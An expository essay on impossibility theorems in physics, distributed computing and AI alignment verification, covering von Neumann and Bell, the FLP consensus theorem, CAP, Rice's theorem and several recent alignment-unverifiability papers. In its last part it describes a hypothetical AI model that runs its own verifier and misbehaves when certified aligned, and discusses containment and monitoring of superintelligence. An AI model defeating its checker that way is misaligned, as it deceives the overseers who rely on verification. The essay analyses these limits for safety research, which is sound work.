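In Mermin's simpler version, the particle's quantum state is "spin +1 along n", and the hidden variable is a second direction m, chosen at random. A measurement along direction a gives +1 if a · (m + n) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The average over all m is the cosine of the angle between a and n, as quantum mechanics requires. Suppose n is the x direction and m is the y direction. The results along x, along y and halfway between are all +1. The sum of the x and y spins is √2 times the spin along the halfway direction, so measuring the sum gives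 √2, although the separate values add up to 2. The rule that values add fails for this particle but still holds on average over m.

Bell then asked what remained of the theorem if averages had to add only for quantities that physicists can measure together. A contradiction still appears in systems more complex than a single spin. Mermin found a very short proof using a 3 × 3 grid of quantities for a pair of spins. Measuring any of them gives +1 or −1, and physicists can measure the three in any row or column together. Quantum mechanics requires their product to be +1 in every row and in two of the columns, and −1 in the remaining column. If all nine quantities had definite values, their product would be +1 when calculated row by row but −1 when calculated column by column.

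Bell found another unstated assumption in his own improved theorem. Each quantity in the grid belongs to a row and a column, and measuring it with the others in its row takes a different apparatus from measuring it with the others in its column. The proof assumes that the quantity has the same value in both cases. Bell saw no general reason to require this, since a result may depend on the whole apparatus.

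The assumption is much harder to give up when the rest of the apparatus is far away, because changing the distant equipment would then have to affect the result here. This happens in Bohm's theory, where a magnet acting on one particle can alter the path of another at any distance. Bell asked whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature. He suggested replacing the arbitrary assumptions of earlier proofs with *locality*, the condition that distant systems do not influence each other in this way. He found such a proof before his article appeared. The journal had left the manuscript in a drawer for over a year, so the proof came out first, in Bell (1964), *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen paradox*.

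A simplified version of the theorem uses pairs of particles that always give opposite results when two distant physicists measure them along the same direction. Each physicist chooses at random among three directions 120° apart. If neither measurement influences the other, each particle must carry an answer, +1 or −1, for all three directions. At least two of the three answers must be equal. So when the physicists choose different directions, the first particle's answers for those two directions are equal at least a third of the time, and the physicists then get opposite results. Quantum mechanics predicts opposite results only a quarter of the time. (The argument also assumes that the physicists' choices are independent of the particles' answers.)

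Bell's theorem, unlike von Neumann's, gave experimenters something to measure. Alain Aspect and others tested related inequalities, mostly with pairs of photons, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. These results rule out local hidden variables under the theorem's assumptions, but Bohm's theory survives because it is not local. Bell kept defending the search for hidden variables, and remarked in 1982 that what impossibility proofs prove "is lack of imagination". Mermin thinks this undervalues Bell's own theorems, and he is right, because they showed which features any surviving theory must have.

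### The dispute over what von Neumann claimed

Bell told a magazine in 1988 that von Neumann's proof was "not merely false but foolish". Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dieks argue that Bell misread it. They disagree with Mermin and Schack about what the sum of two physical quantities, R + S, means when nobody can measure R and S together.

Bub and Dieks read the addition rule as defining R + S to be the quantity whose average equals the sum of the averages of R and S in every ensemble. A definition cannot be false, so the assumption that could fail is the fourth, that the sum of the two operators represents this quantity. In the spin model, the quantity defined this way has the values −2, 0 and 2, and a magnet pointing halfway does not measure it. On this reading, von Neumann proved only that the underlying physical quantities in a hidden-variable theory cannot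 all correspond to operators as they do in quantum mechanics, which is consistent with Bohm's theory.

Mermin and Schack answer that the fourth assumption already allows R + S to be defined as the quantity whose operator is the sum of the operators for R and S. The addition rule is then a substantive claim, and a theory can drop it for dispersion-free groups while keeping the other three assumptions. They argue that von Neumann blamed the third and fourth assumptions and overlooked the second.

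Both sides can quote von Neumann's text. He wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible. Bell took this as a claim about the theory's measurable predictions, but Dieks points out that the preceding sentences concern the link between quantities and operators. Von Neumann also called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished, since quantum mechanics might be wrong, but he saw at present "no reason and no excuse" for talking about causality in nature. *Hilbert-Style Axiomatic Completion* (Mitsch 2022) supports a narrower reading, in which the theorem shows that von Neumann's axioms capture the existing theory's incompatibility with hidden variables.

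Neither side disputes the mathematics or the consistency of Bohm's theory. As with other no-go theorems, logic does not settle which assumption to give up. Bub and Dieks have the better account of what von Neumann claimed, because his caveats show that he did not think every hidden-variable theory was impossible. But Mermin and Schack are right that he overstated how much such a theory would have to give up. A physicist deciding in 1935 whether to look for one would have found the book more discouraging than the theorem justified.

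### What kept physicists from the question

Mermin writes that the proof had "beaten into submission" generations of graduate students who might have tried to build hidden-variable theories. Del Santo partly blames the proof and von Neumann's authority for the near disappearance of such work for over a decade. The best direct testimony comes from de Broglie, who admitted in 1953 that in recent years he had overrated the theorem's reach. But he had first abandoned his guiding-wave theory after criticism at a 1927 conference, five years before von Neumann's book.

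Some physicists knew the theorem only by reputation. Bell could not read the proof when Bohm's papers appeared, because there was no English translation until 1955. Readers who relied on short summaries could easily miss von Neumann's caveats.

The physicists around Bohr in Copenhagen had reasons other than von Neumann's proof for rejecting hidden variables. They thought quantum mechanics was already complete, and Weizsäcker's letter shows that at least one of them did not rely on the proof. When Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli criticised Bohm's theory in the 1950s, they objected that it treated position and momentum differently, and did not say that von Neumann had ruled it out. Einstein, who was not their ally, also disliked the theory. Dieks concludes that there was no organised attempt to use the proof to suppress the question, and suspects that Bell exaggerated the proof's faults because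 he was campaigning against the Copenhagen view.

The letters and articles Dieks cites come mostly from leading physicists, so they are weak evidence of what students heard in lectures. Physical arguments and the success of quantum mechanics probably mattered more to these leading physicists than the theorem did. The theorem probably had more influence on people who could not check it and trusted von Neumann's name. Even without it, physicists might have done little work on hidden variables, since Hermann had found the gap in the proof and still saw no point in looking for hidden variables.

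## The 1985 consensus theorem and the systems built around it

Von Neumann's proof discouraged work on hidden variables partly because few physicists examined its assumptions. By contrast, computer scientists examined the assumptions of a theorem about computer networks that Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published in 1985, and were finding ways around it before the final version was in print. Engineers now use methods from that work in large data centres.

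### The consensus problem

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on several computers and a transfer involves all of them. The computers must either all record the transfer or all discard it. Database designers call this the transaction commit problem. It is a case of *consensus*, in which each computer starts with a value, 0 or 1, and they exchange messages to agree on one value.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) uses a weak definition of consensus. At least one computer must eventually decide on a value, all computers that decide must choose the same value, and none can change its decision later. Both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, which excludes a method that always answers 0. Since no method meets even this weak definition, none meets a stricter one.

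The theorem covers *deterministic* methods, in which a computer's state and the message it receives determine its next step, running on an *asynchronous* network. Every message arrives intact but may take any length of time. Computers may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks. At most one computer may crash, and it gives no warning, so a computer waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

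The theorem is that any such method that never produces conflicting decisions can, under some timing of steps and messages, run forever without reaching a decision.

### How the system can stay undecided

The system is *undecided* if 0 and 1 are both still possible, depending on what happens next. The proof first shows that some starting state is undecided. If the starting values always determined the outcome, some sets of values would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one set into the other one computer at a time, as in 000, 001, 011, 111, would at some point switch the outcome by changing a single computer's value. But if that computer crashes before it sends anything, the others must decide without knowing its value, so they reach the same decision in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

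From any undecided state, the network can deliver any message waiting for a computer P, perhaps after other steps, and leave the system undecided. Suppose instead that delivering the message always settled the outcome, and that delivering it immediately would settle it at 0. Since 1 is still possible, some series of other steps must lead to a state where delivering the message would settle the outcome at 1. One of those steps, the *critical step*, switches the effect of the message from 0 to 1.

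If the critical step happens at a computer other than P, the system ends in the same state whether the step or the message comes first. But one order should give 0 and the other 1, which is a contradiction.

The critical step must therefore happen at P. Suppose P goes silent just before it. The other processes cannot rule out a crash, so they must eventually decide without P. Then P, which was only slow, resumes. The outcome has to be 0 if P receives the message first, and 1 if P takes the critical step first and then receives the message. One of these outcomes contradicts the decision the others have already made.

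The rest of the proof constructs a schedule of message deliveries. The computers wait in a queue, and the one at the front must receive its oldest waiting message, if it has one, before it moves to the back. Message deliveries can always be timed so that the system stays undecided. Every computer keeps running and every message arrives, but no computer ever decides. Gilbert and Lynch (2012) point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that this endless run contains no crash, so the mere possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision.

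The theorem describes the worst case and does not establish how likely an endless run is. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* notes that in practice the chance can be arbitrarily small. The timing of the crash also matters, because Fischer and his colleagues gave a method that always reaches a decision if more than half of the computers work at the start and none crashes later, even if nobody knows which ones are dead.

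### How designers and theorists responded

In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that some leading researchers could not quite believe the result and went over it several times. Designers had been arguing informally that their commit methods worked. The methods in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when one slow computer could make the others wait indefinitely. The theorem showed that every asynchronous commit method has such a window.

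According to Lynch's 1989 survey, one system designer responded to the theorem with "of course" because her experience had already led her to expect it. One team discovered that the guarantee it thought its system provided was impossible, but it continued the project and clarified its claims.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had encouraged this response. They wrote that their results did not show that such problems "cannot be 'solved' in practice", and suggested using more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as finishing with probability 1.

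### Randomness

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, dropped determinism by letting the computers toss coins. Suppose there are N computers and at most t of them may crash, where t is less than half of N. Each round has three steps:

1. Every computer sends its value to all the others and waits for N − t values, since the remaining t might never come.
2. If more than N/2 of all the computers have sent it the same value, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for N − t of these second messages.
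3. If more than t of them propose a value v, it decides v. If at least one does, it takes v into the next round. If all are blank, it tosses a coin for its next value.

At most one value can come from more than half of the computers, so all proposals in a round are for the same value. If one computer receives more than t proposals for v, every other computer receives at least one, because each misses at most t messages. They all start the next round with v and decide v in that round.

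Coin tosses can take a long time to produce agreement. With five computers and t = 2, each computer waits for three values and needs all three to match. If all five toss coins, an unlucky schedule can give every computer a mixed set unless all five tosses match. The chance of all the tosses matching is one in 16 with five computers, and about one in a quadrillion with 51 computers and t = 25. If t is only about √N, the expected number of rounds does not grow with N, because the tosses often produce a large enough majority.

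Ben-Or's protocol gives up the guarantee that every run finishes, although endless runs have a total probability of zero. It is also often slow. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022), it took over 15 years for anyone to prove that the expected running time is finite when the schedule can adapt to the coin tosses.

### Eventual limits on delay

In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer kept the algorithm deterministic but changed the timing assumption. In one version, messages can take any length of time until some unknown moment, after which they all arrive within a fixed limit.

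In their method, the computers make repeated attempts to agree, each led by a coordinator. The coordinator finds a value that a majority of the computers can accept and asks them all to *lock* it. If a majority does so, the coordinator decides on that value; otherwise, another attempt follows. A computer with a lock refuses other values unless it learns of a later lock on a different one. Any two majorities share at least one computer, so once a majority has locked a value, no later coordinator can gather a majority for another.

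Attempts to agree may keep failing while the network is unstable, but no two computers ever decide differently. The method is not guaranteed to finish if the network never stabilizes. It also needs more than half of the computers to keep working, whereas consensus is possible with any number of crashes if the limits on delay are known and always hold.

### Failure detectors and Paxos

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg dropped the assumption that computers have no information about which others have crashed. They added a *failure detector*, a component that gives each computer a list, possibly wrong, of the others that have crashed. Later, with Vassos Hadzilacos, they identified the weakest failure detector that makes consensus possible. It is equivalent to a service that eventually gives every working computer the name of the same working leader. Gilbert and Lynch write that most practical consensus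 methods use such a service.

Nobody can build that detector in a fully asynchronous network, because it would solve consensus and contradict the theorem. Failure detectors therefore move the timing assumption into a separate component, which lets designers study the rest of the method without referring to time. The system still depends on the network behaving well enough for the detector to work.

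Leslie Lamport's Paxos algorithm extends the approach of Dwork and her colleagues to a series of decisions, such as successive updates to a database. Lynch explains that it also allows attempts to reach a decision to overlap and tolerates crashes that erase a computer's working memory. Paxos never produces conflicting decisions, however late the messages are, but it may not finish, since two would-be leaders can keep interrupting each other. Google used it in Chubby, a service that coordinates many of the company's other systems.

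Other researchers relaxed the requirement that all the computers agree on one value. Computers that start with different real numbers can bring them within any chosen distance of each other, even on an asynchronous network, provided that few enough computers are faulty. If the computers may settle on up to k different values, a method exists exactly when at most k − 1 of them can crash, and the 1985 theorem is the case k = 1.

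### Counterexample algorithms

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson first guessed that consensus was possible, and alternated between working on algorithms and impossibility proofs. Lynch had learned the value of alternating in the late 1970s from *mutual exclusion*, the problem of letting n processes take turns with something only one can use at a time, such as a printer. The processes communicate through one shared variable, which each can read and change in a single step. If fairness does not matter, the variable needs only two values, "free" and "busy".

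Lynch and her colleagues proved that the variable needs at least n + 1 values if other processes may overtake a waiting process only a limited number of times. Suppose process 1 is using the printer and the others arrive one by one and wait. If the variable has the same value after process 3 arrives as after process 5 arrives, the first three processes cannot detect whether 4 and 5 have arrived. They can keep taking turns with the printer and overtake process 5 more often than the limit allows.

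They then relaxed the fairness condition to require only that no process waits forever. The proof no longer worked, because process 5 must keep taking steps, and its next step might reveal that it is waiting. They already had a lower bound of n/2, and their failed attempts to raise it to n led them to the algorithm with only about n/2 values. Until then, it had seemed very unlikely that n processes could share fairly without enough values for each to record its presence. In the algorithms they published, the processes together simulate a supervisor that keeps track of which processes are waiting, so the shared variable does not have to.

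Lynch calls this a *counterexample algorithm* because its purpose is to refute a conjecture that something is impossible. The algorithm was not practical. The n/2 lower bound had been proved only under the assumption that processes keep no memory of what they did on earlier turns, and in 1989 nobody knew whether that assumption was necessary.

Some counterexample algorithms contain ideas that are useful elsewhere. Lynch and others had proved a limit on how fast computers can reach approximate agreement if they treat every round independently. Alan Fekete then designed an algorithm that exceeds this limit by using earlier rounds to identify faulty computers and ignoring what they send. It was one of the first demonstrations that detecting computers that send false information could improve results.

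### The CAP theorem and "two of three"

Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented another limit on networked systems in a 2000 lecture, and Seth Gilbert and Lynch proved a version of it two years later. The letters of the *CAP theorem* stand for three properties:

- **Consistency:** the system behaves as if there were a single, up-to-date copy of the data.
- **Availability:** every request eventually receives a response.
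- **Partition tolerance:** the system keeps working when a fault splits the network into parts that cannot communicate.

In the proof, a fault cuts server 1 off from server 2. A customer stores either "red" or "blue" on server 1, and another customer then asks server 2 for the stored value. Server 2 receives the same information in both cases, so it must either risk a wrong answer or never answer. The theorem does not follow directly from the consensus theorem, which assumes that every message arrives.

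Brewer summed up the idea as a rule that a system can have at most two of the three properties. Promoters of "NoSQL" databases, many of which favour availability over consistency, used the rule to argue against traditional databases. The blog Marginally Interesting (2013) complained that citing it looked like a poor excuse for not discussing the design of a particular database.

In *CAP Twelve Years Later*, Brewer (2012) wrote that the "two of three" description of the theorem had always been misleading. The theorem rules out only having both perfect consistency and perfect availability together during a partition. Partitions are rare, so designers have little reason to give up either property the rest of the time. Even during a partition, a designer can choose differently for each operation, and both properties come in degrees. A designer also cannot leave out partition tolerance, because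 a network can split whether or not anyone planned for it.

The overreading began with Brewer's own slogan. People attached to the strict guarantees of traditional databases had disliked an earlier version of his argument, and he chose the slogan to get them to consider a wider range of designs. He later advised designers to detect a partition, limit risky operations while it lasts and repair inconsistencies afterwards. For example, an online shop can accept an order during a partition and charge the customer's card later.

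Brewer's correction also depends on an assumption about time. Gilbert and Lynch show that if messages can take any length of time to arrive, a system that always answers during partitions will sometimes give wrong answers even when there is no partition, because a server cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one. Real systems use a time limit, after which the program must either cancel the operation or go ahead and risk inconsistency. A short limit keeps responses fast but, as Brewer acknowledges, makes the system more often treat a slow network as a broken one.

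## Theorems that alignment cannot be verified

Engineers could work around the 1985 consensus theorem because they knew exactly what it assumed. Several theorems about AI alignment need the same close reading. They concern a *verifier*, a procedure for checking whether an AI system has a stated property, such as never harming anyone. Some show that no verifier is right about every system, and others show that no verifier is both always right and fast. Most build on results that Alan Turing proved in 1936 and Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953.

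### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Running a program and waiting is not enough to decide, because a program that is still running after a year may stop later.

Turing's proof that no procedure solves this problem works by contradiction. It assumes that a procedure called Halts always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts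 is wrong about at least one program.

Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide any non-trivial semantic property for every program. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover non-semantic properties such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

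The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. It assumes that a program with no output lacks the property. (If such a program has it, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Let G be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we write a new program N that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then does whatever G would do. If T stops, N behaves like G and has the property, but if T runs forever, N never produces output and lacks it. A verifier for the property could therefore solve the halting problem by checking whether N has it.

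*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model that defeats an alignment verifier more directly. The model runs the verifier on its own code, then produces a forbidden output if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned".

Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can recognise every aligned program and reject all the others. The theorem applies only if at least one program is aligned, since the property would otherwise be trivial, so it cannot show that aligned systems are impossible.

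### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply these ideas to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a containment program with two parts. Harm(R, D) decides whether running program R on input D would harm people, and Control lets R run if it would not harm anyone and blocks it otherwise.

Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot hurt anyone, and then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. HaltHarm reaches that instruction only if T stops. If Harm could always determine whether HaltHarm would hurt people, it could also always determine whether T stops on I, which Turing proved impossible.

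This covers arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input can contain any program, and that HarmHumans is among its instructions. No procedure can then predict, for every input, whether such a machine will cause harm. But a machine that would carry out HarmHumans on some inputs is already unsafe, and we can know this without a verifier. The theorem leaves open whether developers could build a very capable machine that never carries out HarmHumans.

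*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the related objection that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that solving the problems people want solved does not require running them. Current AI agents routinely write and run programs, which weakens this reply, although their operators can stop any program after a time limit.

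Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict many individual programs, and they expect a practical test for harm to have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Those errors need not be dangerous. A cautious version of Control could block every program that it failed to prove harmless within an hour. It would block some harmless programs but allow no harmful ones, as long as its definition of harm was right. The theorem excludes this version only because it requires Control to allow every harmless run.

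Publicity for the paper claimed more than the paper proved. A Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, said the team had shown control to be "fundamentally impossible". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, had described the result more carefully in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that the team had proved containment unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs".

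In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use another proof based on the halting problem to draw the even wider conclusion that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". They propose that AI agents with different goals should keep one another in check. Their experiments tracked how language models changed their opinions in ten ethical debates, which does not test the mathematical claim. Undecidability limits what people can predict about systems in general, but a particular system may still behave well, whether or not anyone can prove it.

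In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the containment theorem as a limit on deduction. Their other four categories cover limits on learning from data, telling similar causes apart, satisfying competing goals and computing within available resources. They conclude, mainly from the limits on deduction, that 100 per cent guarantees are unattainable, but they add that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable and ask how much certainty is enough.

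Their conclusion is too broad if it rests on Rice's theorem alone, because the theorem allows complete proofs about particular programs. But they also argue that AI systems operate in a physical world whose basic laws nobody fully knows. This second argument applies even to a single program, since a proof about its code does not cover everything its outputs will cause.

### Agarwal's trilemma

In Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, the question is whether a verifier could at least be right and fast on a narrower class of systems. Each system has an alignment score between 0 and 1 and counts as aligned if its score is high enough. A verifier may have three desirable properties:

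- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no verifier has all three, and gives two reasons, a semantic barrier and a statistical barrier.

The *semantic barrier* is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For *Turing-complete* systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, this follows from Rice's theorem. For simpler neural networks, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues about networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They showed that determining whether any input makes such a network break a simple rule is *NP-complete*.

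NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. One such problem is to find on/off settings for a set of switches that satisfy a list of conditions. A network can encode it. Let each switch be an input between 0 and 1, and turn a condition such as "x or y or not z" into

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - x - y).$$

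This equals 0 when x and y are off and z is on, and 1 for every other on/off setting. The network also adds |x − ½| for each input x. Two ReLU units can compute this term, which is largest when x is exactly 0 or 1. With m conditions and n switches, the output can reach m + n/2 only if some setting satisfies every condition. A fast way to check that the output always stays below m + n/2 would therefore also solve the switch problem quickly.

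This half of the semantic barrier is conditional, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast solutions. Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe some problems are easy to check but hard to solve (P ≠ NP), though the question has been open since 1971. It was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* about what would be at risk if AI settled it.

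The *statistical barrier* is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. In limited time, a verifier can test only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of them. A verifier that sees only those outputs must either certify both systems, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

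Agarwal calls the combined result a *trilemma*, because a verifier can have any two of the properties:

| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Exact solvers for small networks, which can take exponential time |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | Tools that certify behaviour over a limited range of inputs |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | A verifier that always answers "aligned" |

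Agarwal places benchmarks and human-feedback scores in the last row, which is generous because an aligned system can still do badly on an imperfect benchmark. These tests are complete only in the sense that they pass every system that scores high enough.

### The threshold example

To illustrate the barriers, Agarwal uses systems with a single parameter, θ. The input x is a number from 0 to 1, and the output is 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 for 96 per cent of inputs and is aligned, while the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 1 for 94 per cent and is not. The two systems give different outputs only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

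Suppose that a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time. A sound verifier cannot certify either of them, and it also has to reject every other aligned system, because all of those give the same nine outputs. In general, n queries divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, and at least one piece has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that piece, the verifier wrongly rejects aligned systems over a range of at least

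$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

With nine queries, this is 0.05.

However, the example fails under Agarwal's definition of a verifier, which gives the verifier the system itself. Here the system is just the number θ, so a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This verifier is sound, complete and almost instantaneous. The proof of the statistical barrier requires that the verifier can only try inputs and look at outputs, a condition the definition does not include.

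Even with that condition, a better choice of queries nearly removes the gap. If the requirement is known, the verifier can query 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, and 0 means it is 0.05 or more. This one query gives the right verdict on every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05, which a sound verifier has to reject. The nine evenly spaced queries do badly because they are placed without regard to the boundary. If the boundary is not known in advance but each query can be chosen after the previous answer, nine queries still locate θ to within 1/512 by repeated halving.

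Restricting the verifier to queries is realistic for an outside auditor who can use a model but not inspect its weights. The developer can read every weight but has difficulty working out quickly what they imply, which is the semantic barrier again. The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP or if the systems are Turing-complete, because the semantic barrier alone then rules out a verifier with all three properties.

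Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU units, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or above over a square of inputs. The verifier used *interval bound propagation*, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. It certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square's area but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more.

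This method is fast because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, the method can only place x − x between −1 and 1. An exact check would be easy for a network this small. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The output is linear within each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner. The network had reached only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may really have broken the rule somewhere in the square. The experiment is evidence about one quick tool and doesn't demonstrate the statistical barrier.

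### Finite systems

Agarwal notes that today's language models are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, because their input length and numerical precision have fixed limits. Only the NP-hardness result applies to these models, and it is a worst-case claim. If P ≠ NP, every fast and sound verifier fails to certify some networks that satisfy the rule, but the network a company wants to release might not be one of them.

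A verifier could in principle try every input to a finite system that always stops. Melo and colleagues point out that an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possibilities. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try. Even one limited to reading 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent that calls a model in a loop may run forever even though each call ends. They propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

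In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this deals with one finite system at a time. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite grid can record any computation that stops, with one row for each step, so the claim that a program never stops is equivalent to a claim about all finite grids. A verifier that could certify safety across every possible finite system would therefore solve the halting problem.

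Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can decide whether any single finite system is safe, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. He worries mainly about AI that rewrites itself, because no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and he no longer counts such a system as general.

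His conclusion depends on letting the system change itself in any way it can. A developer could instead allow a change only after checking a proof that the new version still has the property. Gumbau Mezquita discusses *proof-carrying code*, which works on this principle, but treats it as a sacrifice. The theorem does not show how much useful ability a system would lose under such a rule.

### Proofs about chosen programs

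CSER compares Rice's theorem to a limit on mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a developer who wants one safe program does not need a test that works on all programs.

Programmers have produced such proofs for substantial software. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behavior.

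Neither proof conflicts with Rice's theorem, because the developers designed programs whose properties they could prove, and a computer only had to check the proofs. In Agarwal's terms, a checker that accepts only programs with valid proofs is sound but incomplete, because it rejects correct programs that have no proof. Someone who needs one reliable kernel can accept that.

CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, which is too optimistic about programs that nobody designed to be clear. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *busy beavers*, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Their 2021 paper reports that about 40 machines with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No single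 method can determine whether machines of every size stop, but people resolved these machines with enough work on each kind.

Melo and colleagues apply the idea of chosen programs to AI. They propose starting from a small set of components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also describe a filter that works with any model that always stops. A *judge* program checks each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless default answer. Everything the combined system returns therefore passes the judge's check.

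The filter avoids the need to verify the model but depends entirely on the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned. The later title's claim that such machines "resolve" the undecidability is accurate only in the sense that they make alignment decidable.

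In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts: a *world model* that describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses both to give a quantitative guarantee. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because developers can choose which systems to build and reject any they cannot verify.

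### The difficulty of specifying harm

Critics of these proposals answer that the hard part is stating what to prove. The specification of seL4 describes what happens inside a computer, but harm happens to people outside it and may depend on facts that nobody knew when the system acted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on a similar interaction, and the same ability could then help someone cause harm. Großmann therefore considers it a strong assumption that a world model will be accurate in an open and changing environment. Any guarantee from Guaranteed Safe AI depends on that assumption.

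Agarwal raises a similar problem for verifiers that cover a limited range of inputs. Ensuring that this range matches the inputs the system will receive in use is harder than the verification itself. Theorems about inferring and combining human preferences show further difficulties in writing a specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues think formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, and would not work on a superintelligence. They point out that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and would take the state of the world as its input. The language is not a serious obstacle, because seL4, which has been formally verified, is written in C, and C is Turing-complete in the same sense. The input is a better reason for doubt, and so is the way developers make neural networks, since training produces billions of weights without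 any argument for why they work.

These are strong practical objections, but they are not theorems, and they do not rule out narrower guarantees. For example, a developer could prove, without defining harm in general, that a system never sends data outside a particular network.

### Großmann's case that alignment is not solvable

Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses several of these theorems in a broader argument published in November 2026. He claims that alignment has no clear definition, cannot be solved even when someone specifies a target, and would not be enough to keep society safe. To support the second claim, he cites Agarwal on the difficulty of verification and Alfonseca and colleagues on predicting harm while a system is running. He also argues that training relies on imperfect stand-ins for what people want, so good behaviour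 in training may not carry over to new situations.

His text is more cautious than his title. He calls the verification theorems "general worst-case results" and accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. He also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals, such as limiting an agent to approved actions, but he denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

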